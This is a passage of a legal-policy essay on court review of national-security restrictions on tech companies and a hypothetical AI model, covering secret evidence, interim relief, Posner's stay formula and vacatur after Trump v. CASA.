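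Few lawyers get much practice at this work. Ministers applied to use the procedure only 12 times in the year to June 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). An advocate in Heron's case would also need to understand model testing, and could not simply ask Larkfield's engineers for an explanation.

### LetterOne and the secret technical advice

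The closest British precedent for a secret model test is a case about the forced sale of a broadband company. In 2021 LetterOne, an investment group, bought a small fibre-broadband company later called Upp. Britain sanctioned some of the group's Russian owners the following year. In December 2022 a minister ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp on national-security grounds. LetterOne had offered to limit its access to Upp's sites, data and staff and to accept independent audits. It challenged the order in the High Court. After open and closed hearings, the judge upheld the order (Farbey 2024, *LetterOne v SSBEIS*).

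The minister's officials had no expertise in how an owner might exploit a broadband network, so they relied on the National Cyber Security Centre. Two of its experts concluded that the milder package did not reduce the risks "in any meaningful way". LetterOne received a short summary of that advice more than a year after it sued. The summary mentioned the experts' combined 40 years of experience but not their reasoning. Another judge refused to order disclosure of the underlying documents, but criticised the government for presenting summaries of secret documents so that they looked like the originals.

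LetterOne argued that if officials could summarise this material during the case, they could have done so before the decision. The Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in 2013, when it ruled that the Treasury should have consulted an Iranian bank before shutting it out of Britain's financial markets. Farbey said the duty to consult does not always require as much disclosure as later litigation does. She held that the process was fair because officials had told LetterOne the gist of the risks, met it twice and considered three sets of written arguments.

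Her reasoning is easier to defend in LetterOne's case than it would be in Larkfield's. The experts' advice rested largely on a prediction that hostile actors might put pressure on Upp's owners, which LetterOne could not have disproved by running a test. Larkfield could check whether Heron writes working attack code, provided it knew what the testers had asked.

### How much the challenger must be told

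In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial each needed enough information about the allegations to give effective instructions to a special advocate. A few months later, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied this minimum to suspects living under curfews and other tight restrictions. The government must disclose this much even if doing so would harm national security, or else give up that part of its case.

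According to Ouseley's survey of the cases, British courts apply this minimum to asset freezes as well as restrictions on liberty, but have refused to extend it to some damages claims and to the denial of a refugee's travel document. Larkfield could argue that banning its only product resembles freezing its assets, because either can destroy a business. The government would reply that Larkfield still has its money, staff and other work.

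EU law also requires a minimum of disclosure. In *ZZ* (2013), Britain had refused entry to a man with French and Algerian citizenship for security reasons it would not reveal. The EU's Court of Justice held that the authorities could withhold evidence where disclosure would endanger security, but had to tell him the essence of the grounds. Telling Larkfield only that there were "cybersecurity concerns" would probably be too vague, while telling it that "Heron helps users write attacks on grid controllers" would give it a specific allegation to answer.

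The Court of Justice went further in *Kadi* (2013), about a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism. It held that at least one of the stated reasons for the freeze had to have a solid factual basis. If the authorities refused to show the evidence even to the judges, the court would decide without it. If the judges saw the evidence but Kadi could not, they could consider whether the secrecy made it less persuasive. Later that year, the court applied the same approach when it upheld the removal of sanctions on Fulmen, an Iranian company, because EU governments had not produced evidence for their claim about its nuclear work.

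Giving untested evidence less weight would make sense for a classified AI test, because a result nobody outside the government has checked may reflect a simple mistake in the set-up. It would make less sense for an informant's report if the government has no safe way to let anyone check it.

### What would suit a case about a model

The two kinds of secret evidence against Heron need different treatment, and Larkfield has secrets of its own.

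| Secret | Risk of sharing it | A workable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code that Heron wrote | A leak could enable an attack | A few named Larkfield engineers read it in a secure room |
| The test questions | Larkfield could train Heron to pass those questions | Larkfield gets the settings and results, and a neutral expert runs new questions |
| The intelligence report | Disclosure could expose the informant | Larkfield gets a summary, and a cleared lawyer challenges the rest |
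| Heron's weights and safeguards | A rival or foreign spy could copy them | The expert tests Heron on Larkfield's servers and signs a confidentiality order |

Hiding the code from Larkfield makes little sense, because the company could probably get Heron to write it again. The danger is that the code spreads beyond the company. Ouseley reported that British courts had found confidentiality rings, which limit documents to a few named people, an inadequate substitute for closed hearings. But in many of those cases the government was hiding what it knew from the person it suspected. A ring is more promising when the excluded company made the dangerous product and also wants to keep the details private.

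The simplest improvement in the United States would be to let lawyers with security clearances read the secret evidence, as they already do in Guantánamo detention cases. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have considered an unclassified summary or access for a cleared lawyer when it froze a charity's assets. But the executive grants clearances and can revoke them. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he objected to, and district judges blocked the orders against four of them. Congress could have the court keep a list of lawyers cleared in advance, and require a judge's approval before an agency removed a lawyer from the list during a case.

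The lawyers would need cleared technical experts, since a lawyer reading the test logs might not notice that the testers had used an outdated version of Heron. A summary should include enough detail for Larkfield's engineers to spot such mistakes. For example, it could state that the version of Heron on sale, with its safeguards on, produced working code in 4 of 200 attempts. A summary that said only "Heron presents a serious cyber risk" would be no more useful than the one LetterOne received.

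Larkfield could then ask for a neutral re-run. An expert from the court's list would test Heron on fresh questions of the same type, publish the success rate and seal the code. The re-run needs many attempts to detect a low success rate. If Heron's true success rate is 2 percent and the attempts are independent, 10 attempts would all fail about 82 percent of the time, and Larkfield could wrongly present that result as proof of safety. With 150 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 95 percent. In the United States, the re-run should normally take place during the department's own hearing, because a reviewing court usually won't accept new test results.

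A re-run could show whether Heron can write the code, but not whether the informant is telling the truth. Larkfield might also be able to help check the informant's account, because its usage logs could show whether the foreign group asked Heron for help and what it received. Officials would have a good reason not to ask Larkfield if they suspect that the group has a contact there. Otherwise, keeping the allegation from the company could leave the government with weaker evidence.

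Because Larkfield may know more about Heron than the department does, it should also have to disclose its own tests for the same danger, including the unfavourable ones. A neutral expert who sees Larkfield's safeguards should not work for a competitor soon afterwards. Larkfield's court papers may contain dangerous details too, and a deadline should not force it to file them publicly. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Releases New Procedures for Classified Bid Protests* (2023) describes how the US office that hears disputes over federal contracts handles this. A company submits a classified filing to the agency, and the submission date counts for the deadline.

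These arrangements have to exist before the emergency. LetterOne sued in January 2023 and got its judgment 22 months later, after long arguments over what evidence it could see. If a court began looking for cleared lawyers and experts only after the department banned Heron, Larkfield might have replaced the model before anyone independent had examined the test.

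## How other technology companies fared against national-security restrictions

American courts have sometimes moved much faster than the British court did in LetterOne's case. Several technology companies have won early orders against national-security restrictions within weeks, while others lost after a year or more. The table leaves out Anthropic's cases. It includes two recent disputes over the Pentagon's annual list of "Chinese military companies," one brought by WuXi AppTec, which does research for drugmakers, and the other by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Times are counted from when the lawsuit was filed unless the table gives another starting point.

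| Challenger | Restriction and legal basis | Main claim | Result | Time to ruling | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky (2018) | Act of Congress and a Homeland Security order removing its software from federal computers | Punishment without trial | Lost | 11 months, with appeal | Survived; Commerce banned US sales in 2024 |
| Huawei (2020) | Act of Congress on federal purchasing | Punishment without trial | Lost | 11 months | Survived |
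| WeChat users (2020) | President's order under emergency powers | Free speech | Won interim order | 1 month | Never took effect |
| TikTok (2020) | President's order under emergency powers | Exception in the statute | Won interim order | 9 days | Never took effect |
| Xiaomi (2021) | Pentagon list, triggering an investment ban | Weak evidence, misread statute | Won interim order | 6 weeks | Pentagon gave up |
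| Luokung (2021) | Pentagon list, triggering an investment ban | Weak evidence, misread statute | Won interim order | 2 months | Ban never took effect |
| Huawei (2021) | FCC rule on telecoms subsidies | Agency lacked the power | Lost | 18 months | Survived |
| China Telecom (2022) | FCC revoked its licences | No live hearing | Lost | 13 months | Survived |
| TikTok (2025) | Act of Congress: sell or leave | Free speech | Lost | 8 months, with appeal | Unenforced until a sale in 2026 |
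| DJI (2025–26) | Pentagon list | No notice, weak evidence | Lost, then partly won on appeal | 11 and 22 months | Relisted |
| Hesai (2025–26) | Pentagon list | No notice, weak evidence | Lost, then won on notice | 14 and 27 months | Relisted |
| WuXi AppTec (2026) | Pentagon list | Weak evidence | Won interim order | 8 weeks | Removed, but could return |
| Alibaba (2026) | Act of Congress on its lobbyists | Unconstitutional | Won | 4 months after the ban began | Judge barred enforcement |

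Challengers won early orders in five of the nine cases against the president or an agency, but lost three of the four cases against an act of Congress.

### Why an act of Congress is harder to beat

The APA does not apply to Congress, which can pass a law without compiling a record or giving reasons. A company that Congress restricts by name therefore has to challenge the law under the Constitution. Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, argued that the ban on its products was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person without a trial. The D.C. Circuit held in 2018 that Congress was protecting federal computers, not punishing the company. A federal judge in Texas ruled similarly against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in 2020.

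Kaspersky had also challenged the Homeland Security order that came before the statute. The court dismissed that claim for lack of standing, because the statute would have kept Kaspersky's software off federal computers even if the court had overturned the order. Congress can therefore protect a poorly reasoned order from review by passing a law with the same effect.

TikTok's two cases come closest to a controlled comparison, because they involved the same app and much the same fear of China. In 2020 President Trump tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA, an emergency-powers law that forbids the president to regulate the exchange of "informational materials", even indirectly. The government argued that it was regulating only business dealings, such as those with app stores. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the ban on downloads because its purpose and effect were to stop Americans from sharing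 videos and other content. Congress passed its own TikTok law in 2024, which was not subject to IEEPA's exception, and the Supreme Court upheld it. But the government had also spent those four years gathering evidence and negotiating with TikTok, so the different outcomes can't be attributed to the new law alone.

Free-speech arguments helped users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that Trump tried to ban at the same time. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco found that many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. The government had considerable evidence about China but little about WeChat itself, and it could have tried a narrower measure, such as barring the app from government devices.

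Alibaba's case is the exception among the challenges to statutes because the company won, though only before one trial judge. A law that took effect this summer stops the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also work for a listed Chinese firm. All of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped it, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026), and the judge gave it temporary relief while she considered whether the law was constitutional. In late October she ordered the administration to stop enforcing the ban, as Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklist* (2026) reported. Lobbying is a way of petitioning the government, which the First Amendment expressly protects, so this law was more vulnerable to challenge than a ban on buying a company's equipment.

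### Xiaomi and the chili-sauce maker

On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, on an earlier version of the military-company list. Americans would have had to stop buying its shares in March and sell any they held within a year. The Pentagon gave no explanation until Xiaomi sued, and then produced a two-page memo.

The memo contained two facts, both from Xiaomi's annual report. The company was investing heavily in 5G and AI, which have military uses, and a Chinese ministry had named its founder, Lei Jun, an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". The memo misquoted the legal criteria and simply concluded that Xiaomi met them.

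In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the designation. He accepted that national-security decisions deserve extra deference, but found that the Pentagon had not explained how its facts supported its conclusion. Every serious phone maker was investing in 5G and AI, so designating Xiaomi for doing so could have justified designating almost any Chinese technology company. The Pentagon had also cited Lei's award, which more than 500 entrepreneurs had received, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce and the head of an infant-formula company.

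Contreras also rejected the Pentagon's reading of the statute, which covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a ministry. The Pentagon took this to include companies with only a close association or common purpose with them. Contreras held that the phrase required effective control or common ownership, relying partly on the Pentagon's own regulations. In May he blocked the designation of Luokung, a Chinese mapping company. Because one judge decided both cases within eight weeks, they are weaker evidence of a pattern than two independent rulings would be.

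Congress has since weakened one of the two grounds on which Xiaomi won. In December 2024 it extended the current list to companies "affiliated with" Chinese military and state bodies, and the statute now defines "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association". This is close to the reading Contreras rejected, so a company challenging its listing today would have to win on the evidence.

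WuXi did so this August. The Pentagon had found that a Chinese state-owned company held 5.32 percent of WuXi through an investment fund. But according to its sources, WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund owned about 0.001 percent of the company. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the Pentagon's conclusion "flat-out wrong."

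The Pentagon's other evidence was a table of drug studies at hospitals with links to the Chinese military or defence industry. The Pentagon claimed that WuXi had obtained approval for the studies and run them in partnership with those hospitals, but the table listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The University of Michigan was the applicant for one of the studies, and Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's logic would make the university a Chinese military company too.

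### A prediction about TikTok

A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025, or app stores and hosting companies would have to drop TikTok. The government justified the law by arguing that China could use the app to collect data on about 170 million Americans and secretly manipulate what they saw.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court relied on the first reason. It assumed that the law burdened speech but treated it as content-neutral. The law therefore had to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, which is an easier test to pass than strict scrutiny.

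TikTok argued that nobody had shown China taking its American users' data, and that China had better ways to spy. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It reasoned that the government could act on a reasonable inference about what China might do, since Chinese law can compel companies to help the country's intelligence services and ByteDance had access to the data. TikTok had also offered a detailed security plan, but after long negotiations officials concluded that they could not check whether the company was following it. The Court also deferred to that judgement.

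The government's weak evidence helps explain why Xiaomi won, but the strength of the evidence explains less about why TikTok lost. Neither case had public proof that the company had done what the government feared. The cases differed in what the government had to show. The Pentagon had to find that Xiaomi was affiliated with the Chinese military, and its evidence did not bear on that. In TikTok's case, Congress had already identified the company, and the government had to defend a prediction. Similarly, an AI law that lets officials act when a model "could" enable an attack would be easier to defend than one that requires them to find that the model has already enabled one.

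### What courts let the Pentagon infer

The case of DJI, a Chinese drone maker, shows how much discretion officials have when they describe their sources accurately. The Pentagon relied on a news article about a title that a Chinese planning agency had given to DJI and more than 1,600 other technology centres. According to the article, holders of the title received subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that the article did not prove it had received any.

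In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia, writing for the D.C. Circuit, accepted the Pentagon's inference because companies generally take tax breaks they are entitled to. He also rejected a comparison with Volkswagen and Nissan, which held the same title but were not on the list. Officials have to explain departures from their earlier decisions, but the Pentagon had never considered those companies. By the same reasoning, Larkfield could not defeat a ban on Heron just by naming an equally capable rival that the Commerce Department had not yet examined.

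The court did send back one issue, the Pentagon's finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation for that finding in the public version, and the trial judge had upheld it using other evidence in the file, without reading the secret version. Under *Chenery*, he could not uphold the finding for reasons the Pentagon might never have had.

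DJI lost its due-process claim, but four days later a different panel ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on a similar claim. The outcomes differed partly because the companies' lawyers made different arguments. DJI argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its trade, which was hard to believe because it was the market leader. Hesai argued that the label automatically barred it from certain government contracts, and Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that this was enough. DJI faced the same kind of bar, but its lawyers did not argue this on appeal.

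The Pentagon had warned that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to China. Garcia wanted a specific reason to think Hesai would do so, particularly since Hesai already knew the Pentagon was interested in it.

The FCC, by contrast, won both of its cases after giving the companies a chance to respond. China Telecom's American subsidiary received notice and several chances to reply in writing before it lost its licences, and the D.C. Circuit held that the company was not entitled to a live hearing. In Huawei's case, the FCC had taken public comments on its rule. The Fifth Circuit also deferred under *Chevron* to the FCC's view of its own powers, something a court could not do now.

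### When the ruling is not the end

After Xiaomi won its injunction, the Treasury Department confirmed that Americans could trade its shares, according to Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi's Securities*. The government agreed in May 2021 to end Xiaomi's designation. President Biden withdrew the TikTok and WeChat orders the next month, but Congress passed its own law on TikTok less than three years later.

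Hesai had a shorter reprieve. Government lawyers reportedly concluded in 2024 that they could not defend its first listing (WTTL, *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DOD Relief*). That October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company with more evidence. It listed Hesai again in June 2026, two months before the company won its appeal.

WuXi may face the same problem. The Pentagon removed it from the list on 10 November but reserved the right to relist it on other grounds, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). Boasberg had said that his order would not prevent a new designation with accurate evidence and a proper explanation. Those conditions protect a company that objects that the government has its facts wrong, but if the objection is that officials are determined to punish the company, its first victory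 may only teach them to justify the next designation better.

TikTok lost in court but kept operating, apart from a few hours offline around the deadline. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he repeatedly extended that instruction. A group of mostly American investors took control of the US business in January 2026, a year after the deadline. Until then, TikTok depended on the president's goodwill. An AI developer in that position would have a strong reason to avoid criticising the administration.

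### What the record predicts for an American developer

Thirteen cases are too few for a precise forecast, and they may not be representative because companies choose whether to sue. The Pentagon's June list named 188 companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but only a few have sued. Companies with the best evidence have the most reason to sue, so the others on the list might do worse if they sued. The five early wins were interim orders, which generally require a company to show only that it is likely to win or, in some courts, that it has raised serious questions.

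With those reservations, the record suggests that Larkfield would have a good chance of winning an early court order if the department banned Heron based on a short memo that misread its sources. Suppose a study found that 30 percent of Heron's answers to a set of hacking questions contained working attack code. If the department reported that Heron had written 30 percent of the attack code found online, it would repeat the mistake about WuXi. But if it described the study accurately and inferred that criminals would use Heron, Larkfield would be closer to DJI's position and would probably lose that argument.

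A federal purchasing ban passed by Congress would be even harder to overturn, unless Congress was plainly punishing the company. The opposing rulings on Anthropic suggest that courts could rule either way on an order based on a short memo and a prediction about a supplier's behaviour.

Past cases give much less guidance on an order that keeps an American company's model from the American public. Judges gave the Pentagon extra deference because its list concerned both national security and foreign affairs. Banning Heron because it might help American criminals has little to do with foreign affairs, so a judge could reasonably defer less. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court stressed the app's scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary, and cautioned that a law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis.

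Unlike Larkfield, most of these companies faced restrictions because of who owned them or whom they might be working for. TikTok could satisfy Congress by changing its owner. A sale would not help Larkfield, because Heron could write attack code just as well under a new owner. None of these courts had to decide how much evidence the government needs when the danger comes from what the product itself can do.

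## How fast courts act and how far their orders reach

A developer with a strong case can still lose its market if the ruling comes too late. Courts have acted very quickly in some cases and taken most of a year in others.

| Dispute | Starting point | First rulings | Last ruling so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | President Truman seizes the steel mills, 8 April 1952 | 1 day: emergency order refused; 21 days: seizure blocked | 55 days: Supreme Court rules against Truman |
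| Pentagon Papers | Government sues the *New York Times*, 15 June 1971 | Same day: publication halted | 15 days: Supreme Court allows publication |
| TikTok | President Biden signs the sale-or-ban law, 24 April 2024 | 226 days: appeals court upholds it | 268 days: Supreme Court upholds it |
| Anthropic, California | Pentagon designation, 3 March 2026 | 23 days: injunction | 177 days: designation set aside |
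| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | Pentagon designation, 3 March 2026 | 36 days: stay refused | 206 days: designation upheld |

The steel case was quick partly because the facts were simple. Truman had taken the mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the courts mainly had to decide whether he had the power. A case about an AI emergency would often depend on disputed test results, which makes haste riskier. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court ruled four days after hearing argument about a 47-volume study. Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish".

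TikTok's owner had 270 days before the ban on the app took effect, and the Supreme Court ruled on day 268. A delayed start date gives judges time to rule before anyone loses anything under a law, but an emergency order takes effect immediately.

In California, Judge Lin held a video conference the day after Anthropic sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She ruled 16 days later, after both sides had filed written arguments. The D.C. Circuit agreed to move quickly, but after the May hearing its judges asked for extra briefs, added a second petition to the case and accepted arguments until August. They ruled 129 days after the hearing.

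Even a ruling as fast as Lin's would have come too late to help Anthropic much with the Fable 5 restriction. If Anthropic had sued on 12 June, when the Commerce Department's letter arrived, a judge taking as long as Lin did would have ruled on 29 June, one day before the department lifted the restriction. Lin also suspended her March order for seven days so that the government could appeal, and a similar pause would have delayed any relief until July.

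### When a judge will suspend an order

The Supreme Court set out the usual test for a stay in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian facing deportation, wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his asylum claim. The Court told judges to consider whether the challenger has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure others, and where the public interest lies. The last two factors merge when the government is the opponent. Judges use a very similar test for a preliminary injunction, which orders officials to do or stop doing something while a case continues.

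The Supreme Court reasoned in *Nken* that deportation isn't always an irreparable harm, because people who win their cases can return. Three years later the government told the Court that it had overstated how reliably it helped those people return. A court that decides within days often has to trust the government's account of how much harm a mistake would do.

The D.C. Circuit applied the test to Anthropic in April. It called the legal questions novel and difficult, and considered the harms without deciding whether the company was likely to win. Lost revenue usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, because a court can order repayment, but Anthropic's losses counted because it had no way to recover them from the government.

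The judges treated Anthropic's constitutional claims as mainly financial. They reasoned that an earlier hearing would have helped Anthropic only to save contracts, and that the company had not shown it was now afraid to speak. They cited Claude's climb to second place in the App Store as evidence that the dispute had been good for business. They held that the burden on the military outweighed Anthropic's losses.

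Leaving out the merits weakens that reasoning, because the balance of harms would have been the same however strong the company's case was. The burden on the military also depended on what a stay would require. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. A stay with the same condition might have removed much of the burden, although contractors could still have used Claude in work for the Pentagon.

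The government also argued that section 4713's review provision gave the D.C. Circuit no power to grant a stay, but the judges didn't need to decide this. Congress should state expressly in an AI law whether the reviewing court can grant a stay, so that nobody has to litigate the question while a model is offline.

In 1986 Judge Richard Posner turned the test for interim relief into a formula. A judge should grant relief if

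P × Hc > (1 − P) × Hg

where P is the challenger's chance of winning, Hc is the harm to the challenger if the judge wrongly refuses, and Hg is the harm to the other side if the judge wrongly agrees.

Suppose the Commerce Department suspends Larkfield's model, Heron. The suspension costs the company and its users $10 million a day, and a full ruling will take 30 days. Larkfield has a 60 percent chance of winning. If Heron is as dangerous as the department believes, there is a 20 percent chance of an attack in those 30 days, and an attack would do $1 billion of damage.

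| Larkfield's argument | Expected cost of refusing a stay | Expected cost of granting one | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers used the wrong version, and Heron is safe | 60% × $300 million = $180 million | 40% × 20% × $1 billion = $80 million | Grant |
| Heron may be dangerous, but the department gave no notice | $180 million | 20% × $1 billion = $200 million | Refuse |
| The testers used the wrong version, and the court can rule in 5 days | $30 million | About $15 million | Grant, though much less is at stake |

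The second row departs from Posner's formula, under which the other side suffers no wrongful harm if the challenger deserves to win. Winning on a point about notice wouldn't make Heron safer, so the judge should count the whole danger. No judge will know these figures in practice, but the last row shows that a faster ruling reduces the harm from both kinds of mistake.

Judges can also attach conditions to their orders. In May 1952 the Supreme Court let the government keep the steel mills while it considered the case, but barred any change to pay or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. A judge could similarly let Heron return for customers Larkfield can identify, but not for anonymous users.

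### Who bears the cost while the case runs

A developer usually can't recover what it loses when a judge refuses to suspend an unlawful order, but if the judge suspends a justified one, the victims of an attack bear the loss. In an ordinary lawsuit, a company that wins an early injunction posts a bond to compensate the other side if the injunction proves wrong. Lin set Anthropic's bond at $100. Even a large bond wouldn't help much in Larkfield's case, because it would compensate the government and not a hospital that had lost power.

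The Supreme Court has recently given more weight to the government's side. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) notes that the Court tends to treat any order blocking a government policy as a harm to the government. A judge who follows that approach will count that harm against Larkfield before considering whether Heron is dangerous.

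A duty judge available at any hour could help at the start of a case. American magistrate judges already take urgent warrant applications outside office hours. French administrative courts have 48 hours to rule when someone alleges a serious and clearly illegal violation of a fundamental freedom. A duty judge might have postponed the Fable 5 letter for a day. But Anthropic's California case already had a judge within a day, and written arguments took up most of the next two weeks. A duty judge would save more time if the court also had a technical expert ready to rerun the test.

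Under automatic review, the government would have to bring its order to a judge even if nobody sued. The Supreme Court already requires something like this after an arrest without a warrant. Under *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), a judge must normally decide within 48 hours whether the police had probable cause. An equivalent rule for AI would help small developers that can't afford to sue, and developers that are afraid to antagonise their regulator.

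A judge who reviews an order within 48 hours and sees only the department's file may nearly always approve it, and a later judge may then hesitate to disagree. The first check should therefore cover only a few points, such as whether the department has identified its legal power, the version of the model and the reason it couldn't wait. The judge should then set a date for a proper hearing. The July FRONTIER Act's ban on early review would rule out most of this process.

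### What the court can order

A court can declare that the government acted unlawfully without ordering anyone to do anything. It can also issue an injunction, which is an order that officials must obey or risk punishment for contempt. It can vacate a rule or order, remand it to the agency, or do both. While a case continues, section 705 of the APA lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency's action, which works like a temporary vacatur.

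In March, Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, issued an order combining an injunction with a section 705 stay, and in August she granted all four of the final remedies. The government objected that a court cannot issue a declaration against the president. Lin answered that Trump was not a defendant and that the relief applied to the agencies carrying out his order. She also refused the government's request to suspend her final ruling for a week.

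### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

Those remedies protected one company, but an order blocking a national policy may also protect people who never sued. In 2025, three trial judges issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Judiciary Act of 1789, on which federal courts rely for their power to issue injunctions, generally doesn't allow such injunctions.

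A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but other people may benefit only incidentally. In the Court's example, one plaintiff sues a neighbour who plays loud music. The only workable remedy is to have the music turned off, which benefits the whole street. Sohoni (2026), in *In CASA You Missed It*, observes that the Court said almost nothing about how to tell when a narrower order is unworkable.

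The Court also left open vacatur under the APA, class actions, and broad relief for states. About two weeks later, a trial judge blocked the citizenship order nationwide again, as Reason's *Nationwide Injunctions, a Crucial Check on Presidential Power, Are Not Dead Yet* (2026) recounts. The Ninth Circuit upheld a nationwide injunction for a group of states because people move across state borders. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court held the citizenship order unconstitutional.

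The Congressional Research Service tracked 34 nationwide injunctions from the five months before *CASA*. A year after that ruling, 14 were still in force. Five others had been overturned or withdrawn, but only one of those five decisions relied even partly on *CASA*.

Courts issued just 16 new nationwide injunctions in the year after *CASA*, but Trump also signed fewer executive orders, 104 compared with 164 in the shorter period before the ruling. The rate fell from 21 injunctions per 100 executive orders to about 15. This comparison is crude because many of the injunctions blocked other kinds of action, but it suggests that *CASA* explains only part of the fall in injunctions. States were plaintiffs in only three of the 16 cases, so broad relief has not been limited to state governments.

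Class actions have had mixed results. Two of the 34 injunctions became orders protecting a nationwide class, which had the same practical effect. But the Supreme Court suspended another classwide injunction. In 2026 the Eighth Circuit suspended an order protecting a large group of protesters whom the trial judge had not yet certified as a class, calling it "just a universal injunction by another name". The Congressional Research Service notes that certification can be slow and expensive, although some scholars think it is usually easier in cases against the government.

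### The dispute over vacatur

The most important open question for an AI safety rule is whether a court can still cancel it for everyone. Under the APA, courts must "hold unlawful and set aside" defective agency action. Bloomberg Government's *Top Court’s Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law* notes that lower courts have long read those words as allowing them to vacate a rule, which has the same practical effect as a universal injunction.

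Critics read "set aside" more narrowly. *Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act* argues that the provision doesn't concern remedies, and that a court sets a rule aside by refusing to apply it in the case it is deciding. The Supreme Court left the dispute unresolved in *United States v. Texas* (2023), according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*. Justice Gorsuch doubts that the APA authorises vacatur, while Justice Kavanaugh thinks it does. The Biden administration's solicitor general raised the objection in that case, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, so it isn't confined to one party.

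Sohoni argues that *CASA* strengthens the case for vacatur. The majority relied partly on court decisions from the 1820s and 1870s to interpret a 1789 statute. If practice decades after a law's enactment helps show what the law means, then later practice should also help show what the APA, enacted in 1946, means. In 1954 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that had vacated broadcasting rules, and by 1989 the D.C. Circuit was calling vacatur the ordinary result when a rule is unlawful.

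Sohoni filed a brief opposing the government in *CASA*, so she is not neutral, but the history is hard to dismiss. The Court's recent practice also supports her. When it let fuel producers sue over California's car rules in 2025, their standing depended on a court's ability to invalidate the federal approval.

Lower courts have mostly refused to apply *CASA* to vacatur or section 705 stays. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* describes one such ruling, which followed a 2025 First Circuit decision declining to limit APA relief to an association's identified members. A developer challenging a rule can therefore still ask for vacatur, but the Supreme Court could take that remedy away.

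### One developer defeats a testing rule

Suppose the Commerce Department requires all ten frontier developers to spend six weeks testing whether each new model can help someone attack a power grid. One developer, Larkfield, sues alone and wins because the department never answered a serious objection to the test.

| What the judge orders | Larkfield | The other nine developers |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Free in practice, if officials respect the ruling | Still bound |
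| Injunction protecting Larkfield | Free | Still bound |
| Injunction protecting a class of developers | Free | Free, if the judge certifies the class |
| Section 705 stay, before the final ruling | Free for now | Free for now |
| Vacatur | Free | Free |
| Remand without vacatur | Still bound | Still bound |

A class action would be difficult here because a class must have too many members for them all to join one lawsuit, and courts often look for about 40. Ten developers could easily sue together or have a trade association sue for them.

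If only Larkfield is exempt from the rule, it can launch each model six weeks before its rivals, which gives them a strong reason to sue too. Other trial judges don't have to follow the first ruling, so some developers may lose. The department might not appeal Larkfield's victory, because a defeat in a higher court would exempt everyone. The rule would then apply only to companies that had lost or had not sued, regardless of how dangerous their models were.

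A single exemption can also undo much of a safety rule's benefit. Suppose each of the ten developers has a 2 percent chance a year of releasing a dangerous model without the test, and a 0.2 percent chance with it. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases a dangerous model in a year is as follows.

| Developers exempt from the test | Chance of at least one dangerous release in a year |
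|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Larkfield only | 3.8% |
| Five | 10.5% |
| All ten | 18.3% |

Exempting only Larkfield nearly doubles the risk, but vacatur multiplies it by nine. If the test works and the department can probably repair its explanation, the judge should consider remand without vacatur, or delaying vacatur by, say, 90 days. That would be unfair to Larkfield, which won its case, but only temporarily. If Larkfield had shown that the test measured nothing useful, cancelling the rule for everyone would reduce safety only slightly.

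The problem doesn't arise when a safety group challenges the approval of a single model, such as Heron. A judge can't take the model off the market only for the group's members, so even under *CASA*, complete relief would apply to everyone.

### Should one judge be able to stop a national rule?

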